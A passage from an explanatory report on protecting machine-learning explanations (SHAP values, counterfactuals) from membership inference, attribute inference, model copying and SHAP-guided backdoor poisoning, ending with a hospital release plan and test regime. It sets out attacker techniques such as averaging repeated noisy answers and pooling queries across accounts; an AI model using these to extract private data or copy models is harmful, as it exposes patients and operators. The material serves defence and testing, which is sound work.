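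The 3.3% figure is weak evidence about whether people can still use the explanations, because Ben Hmida and colleagues measured usefulness by how little an explanation changed when the image changed slightly. A saliency map that was always blank would score perfectly on that measure. A hospital would have to check separately whether clinicians or auditors could still use the altered explanations.

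Noise also worked well against attacks on hidden attributes. In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, it cut attack success by up to 49%, to nearly the level of guessing, and made the attack slightly more successful in only 9 of 128 tests. The benefit varied by explanation method. On the hospital data, noise reduced the success of the attack on patients' race by 43% with SHAP but by only 3% with LIME. Most measures of how well the explanations matched the model stayed stable.

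Noise was much less effective against model copying. Oksuz and colleagues report that when Yan and colleagues perturbed the explanations an attacker used to train a copy, the copy's accuracy changed by 0.49 percentage points on pictures of house numbers and 0.65 on small colour photographs. A perturbed explanation can look different to a reader and still contain the overall pattern that the copy learns from.

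### Private counterfactuals and randomised rankings

Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano built differential privacy into the generator that produces counterfactuals. According to Oksuz and colleagues, copies trained on these private counterfactuals agreed with the original model less often, at a rate close to that of copies trained without counterfactuals. The private counterfactuals kept some of their value to users. An operator can also return fewer or less precise counterfactuals, but this gives less help to people who want to know what to change. In every case, the operator should check that the suggested change would alter the decision.

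Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *XRand*, designed a defence against the backdoor attack in which Severi and colleagues used SHAP values to poison malware detectors. It first adds up the SHAP values for the company's own training files and ranks the features. Each of the top features then either keeps its place or swaps with one of the next τ features. The probability that it keeps its place is

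$$p = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + \tau - 1}$$

where β sets the strength of the protection. With τ = 50 and β = 3.89, *p* is one half, so about five of the top ten features would move. The method favours the swaps that do the least damage to the explanation's fit with the model. It then adjusts each file's explanation as little as possible to agree with the new order.

The defence reduced the backdoor's success rate against a boosted-tree detector from 77.8% to 10.2% when 1% of the training data was poisoned. In an example the researchers show, fewer than ten of the 2,351 SHAP values changed noticeably. But they set the number of protected features equal to the number in the attacker's backdoor, which a real vendor would not know. They also tested the defence only against backdoors, so its effect on copying and privacy attacks is unknown.

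*XRand* deliberately misreports which features mattered most. That may be acceptable in a malware detector if the vendor tells customers, but it would be hard to defend in a letter to a patient who is entitled to know the procedure "actually applied" to their data.

### Protecting all the outputs together

A service usually returns a prediction along with the explanation, and a defence for one can leave the other open to attack. *MemGuard* (2019) adds carefully chosen noise to a model's confidence scores so that an attacker's classifier misjudges who was in the training data, without changing the predicted label. Liu, Wu and colleagues tested it in *Please Tell Me More* against the explanation-guided attack described earlier. Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack still reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that an attack gives a randomly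 chosen member of the training data a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. *MemGuard* had hidden the signal in the confidence scores, but the attack could still use the feature rankings.

An attacker can also use one output to correct another. Suppose a hospital adds noise to the SHAP values (2, 2) and releases (3.1, 1.9) with the exact score, 2. The attacker knows that the base value is −2, so the true SHAP values must add up to 4. The noisy values add up to 5. Subtracting half the excess from each gives (2.6, 1.4), which has a smaller total squared error than the released values. The hospital should therefore round the score or leave it out.

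### Query limits, identity checks and stored reports

Query limits work against attacks that need many answers, provided the operator knows who is asking. An operator can tie each account to a verified person or organisation and count the queries of linked accounts together. It could also limit the amount of information released rather than the number of queries, so that a gradient counts for far more than a yes-or-no answer.

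Stored reports need the ordinary protections for sensitive records. Oksuz and colleagues list authentication, minimum necessary access, encryption, limits on storage time and access logs. A hospital can delete a report's SHAP values and recompute them if someone contests the decision, as long as it keeps the model version, the settings and the patient's original record. If the report included random noise, the hospital must also keep what it needs to reproduce that noise, because new noise would give an attacker a second measurement of the same values.

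Restricting access to the model also makes its explanations harder to falsify. Pachl and colleagues found that most published attacks on explanations assume the attacker knows the model's architecture, weights and explanation method.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Researchers often test a new defence with an attack designed before the defence existed, but a real attacker can learn about the defence and adapt. *MemGuard* appeared to beat earlier defences in its developers' tests. A year later, *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) found that those tests had not included attackers who adapt to the defence and had underestimated the privacy risk.

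An attacker can adapt by averaging repeated answers. Suppose a hospital's portal adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each SHAP value whenever someone opens a report. An intruder who knows the small model's weights and averages can open the report once and work out the patient's *a* with a typical error of 0.5 and *b* with an error of 1. Averaging the SHAP values from 100 openings reduces these errors to 0.05 and 0.1. Adding the noise once and storing the result stops this attack, and *XRand* likewise makes its swaps once and keeps them. A permanent change protects the model less well than the patient's data, because someone copying the model can average over many different inputs, each with its own noise. *Towards a Game-theoretic Understanding of Explanation-based Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) notes that earlier studies of membership inference from explanations had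 analysed only a single interaction with the model, so they could not have revealed the effect of repetition.

An attacker can also split the queries among many accounts, so a test of query limits should pool the answers from as many accounts as a determined person could open, and check whether the monitoring system detects this.

A third option is to generate explanations from a surrogate model instead. If they work as well as the official explanations did before noise was added, the noise achieves little.

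*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) is an example of stricter testing, though its defence does not concern explanations. The researchers protected vulnerable training images with eight decoy images each and assumed that the attacker knew and could query every decoy. On unprotected images, this attacker found 24% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 17% for a simpler attack. On protected images, it found at most 1%, no better than guessing. Because the researchers had first shown that this attacker was stronger than the standard one, its failure is good evidence for the defence, though they do not claim that the defence will withstand every future attack.

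An operator can apply the same standard by giving testers a full description of the defence and letting them retrain their attack on the protected explanations. Only the random numbers and passwords should stay secret.

### A release plan for a hospital risk model

Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate each patient's chance of an unplanned return within 30 days. The inputs include age, diagnoses, blood tests and prescriptions. Nurses nearly always follow the estimate when they decide who gets a home visit, so the hospital prepares to explain these decisions to patients under the GDPR.

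| Recipient | What they receive | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | A letter with the main facts behind the result, how to correct them and, where useful, one change that would have altered it | Identity check; no scores or SHAP values |
| Clinician | A risk band, error rates for similar patients and a short reason | Only for patients in their care; the hospital logs each view |
| Auditor | The model in use, exact explanations, logs and outcomes by patient group | Work on hospital computers; exports need approval |
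| Developer | Exact explanations for an approved set of test records | Separate computers; no access to current patients' reports |

The hospital protects the model by leaving detail out of the letter rather than adding noise, because noise could change which reasons the letter lists. The letter may still mention a diagnosis or a prescription, so staff handle it like any other part of the medical record. The hospital keeps the exact SHAP values for a contested decision until the dispute ends and deletes those for other decisions after 30 days.

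The plan has to pass the following tests before release. The limits are examples, and each hospital would need to set and justify its own.

1. Staff compare 300 letters with the model's behaviour. The facts must match the record, and any suggested change must really alter the result. One failure stops the release. If all 300 pass, the hospital can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of letters are wrong.
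2. Testers run a membership attack on 5,000 patients from the training data and 5,000 others, allowing 50 false positives. The explanation may raise the share of members found by at most half a percentage point, overall and in each patient group large enough to measure. Suppose the attack finds 60 members from predictions alone, 190 with SHAP values and 66 with letters. SHAP values add 2.6 points and fail, while letters add 0.12 and pass. If predictions alone expose many people, the hospital has to change the model.
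3. Testers who have one stolen letter try to infer sensitive facts that it does not mention, such as HIV status. They must do no better than someone who knows only the patient's age, sex and the facts the letter does mention.
4. Testers collect letters through ten accounts and train a copy of the model. Its fidelity may exceed that of a copy trained on decisions alone by at most one percentage point.
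5. Clinicians judge cases that include wrong predictions. Those who see the short reason must reject at least as many wrong predictions as those who see only the risk band and error rates.
6. A tester with an ordinary nurse's account tries to open other patients' reports. The tester also opens one permitted report 100 times to check that the content never varies, and looks for deleted reports in the backups.

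The hospital repeats the tests after every model update and whenever researchers publish a relevant new attack. It withdraws the affected explanation if a test fails, if an audit finds letters that don't match the model, or if staff find in the logs that someone has been collecting reports. Patients still have a right to an explanation, so staff write the letters by hand from the technical record in the meantime. If staff cannot establish how the model reached its results, the hospital stops using the model for these decisions.

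If exact SHAP values leak, the hospital treats it as a leak of medical records and tells the patients affected. Retraining the model would not help them, because anyone who knows the old weights can still work out their test results from the stolen values.

For a malware detector, the most important test is the evasion test described earlier. The vendor would replace the detector if its exact feature rankings leaked. In a power grid, control-room staff need to know which sensors caused an alarm, but few other people do. The grid company could therefore show these explanations only inside the control room, and it would check that alarms still reach the staff when the explanation system fails. Police would disclose different information to suspects, defence experts and judges, as described earlier, with closed court review only where a protective order would reveal too much. They should not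 delete a report after 30 days, because a defendant may need it as evidence years later.
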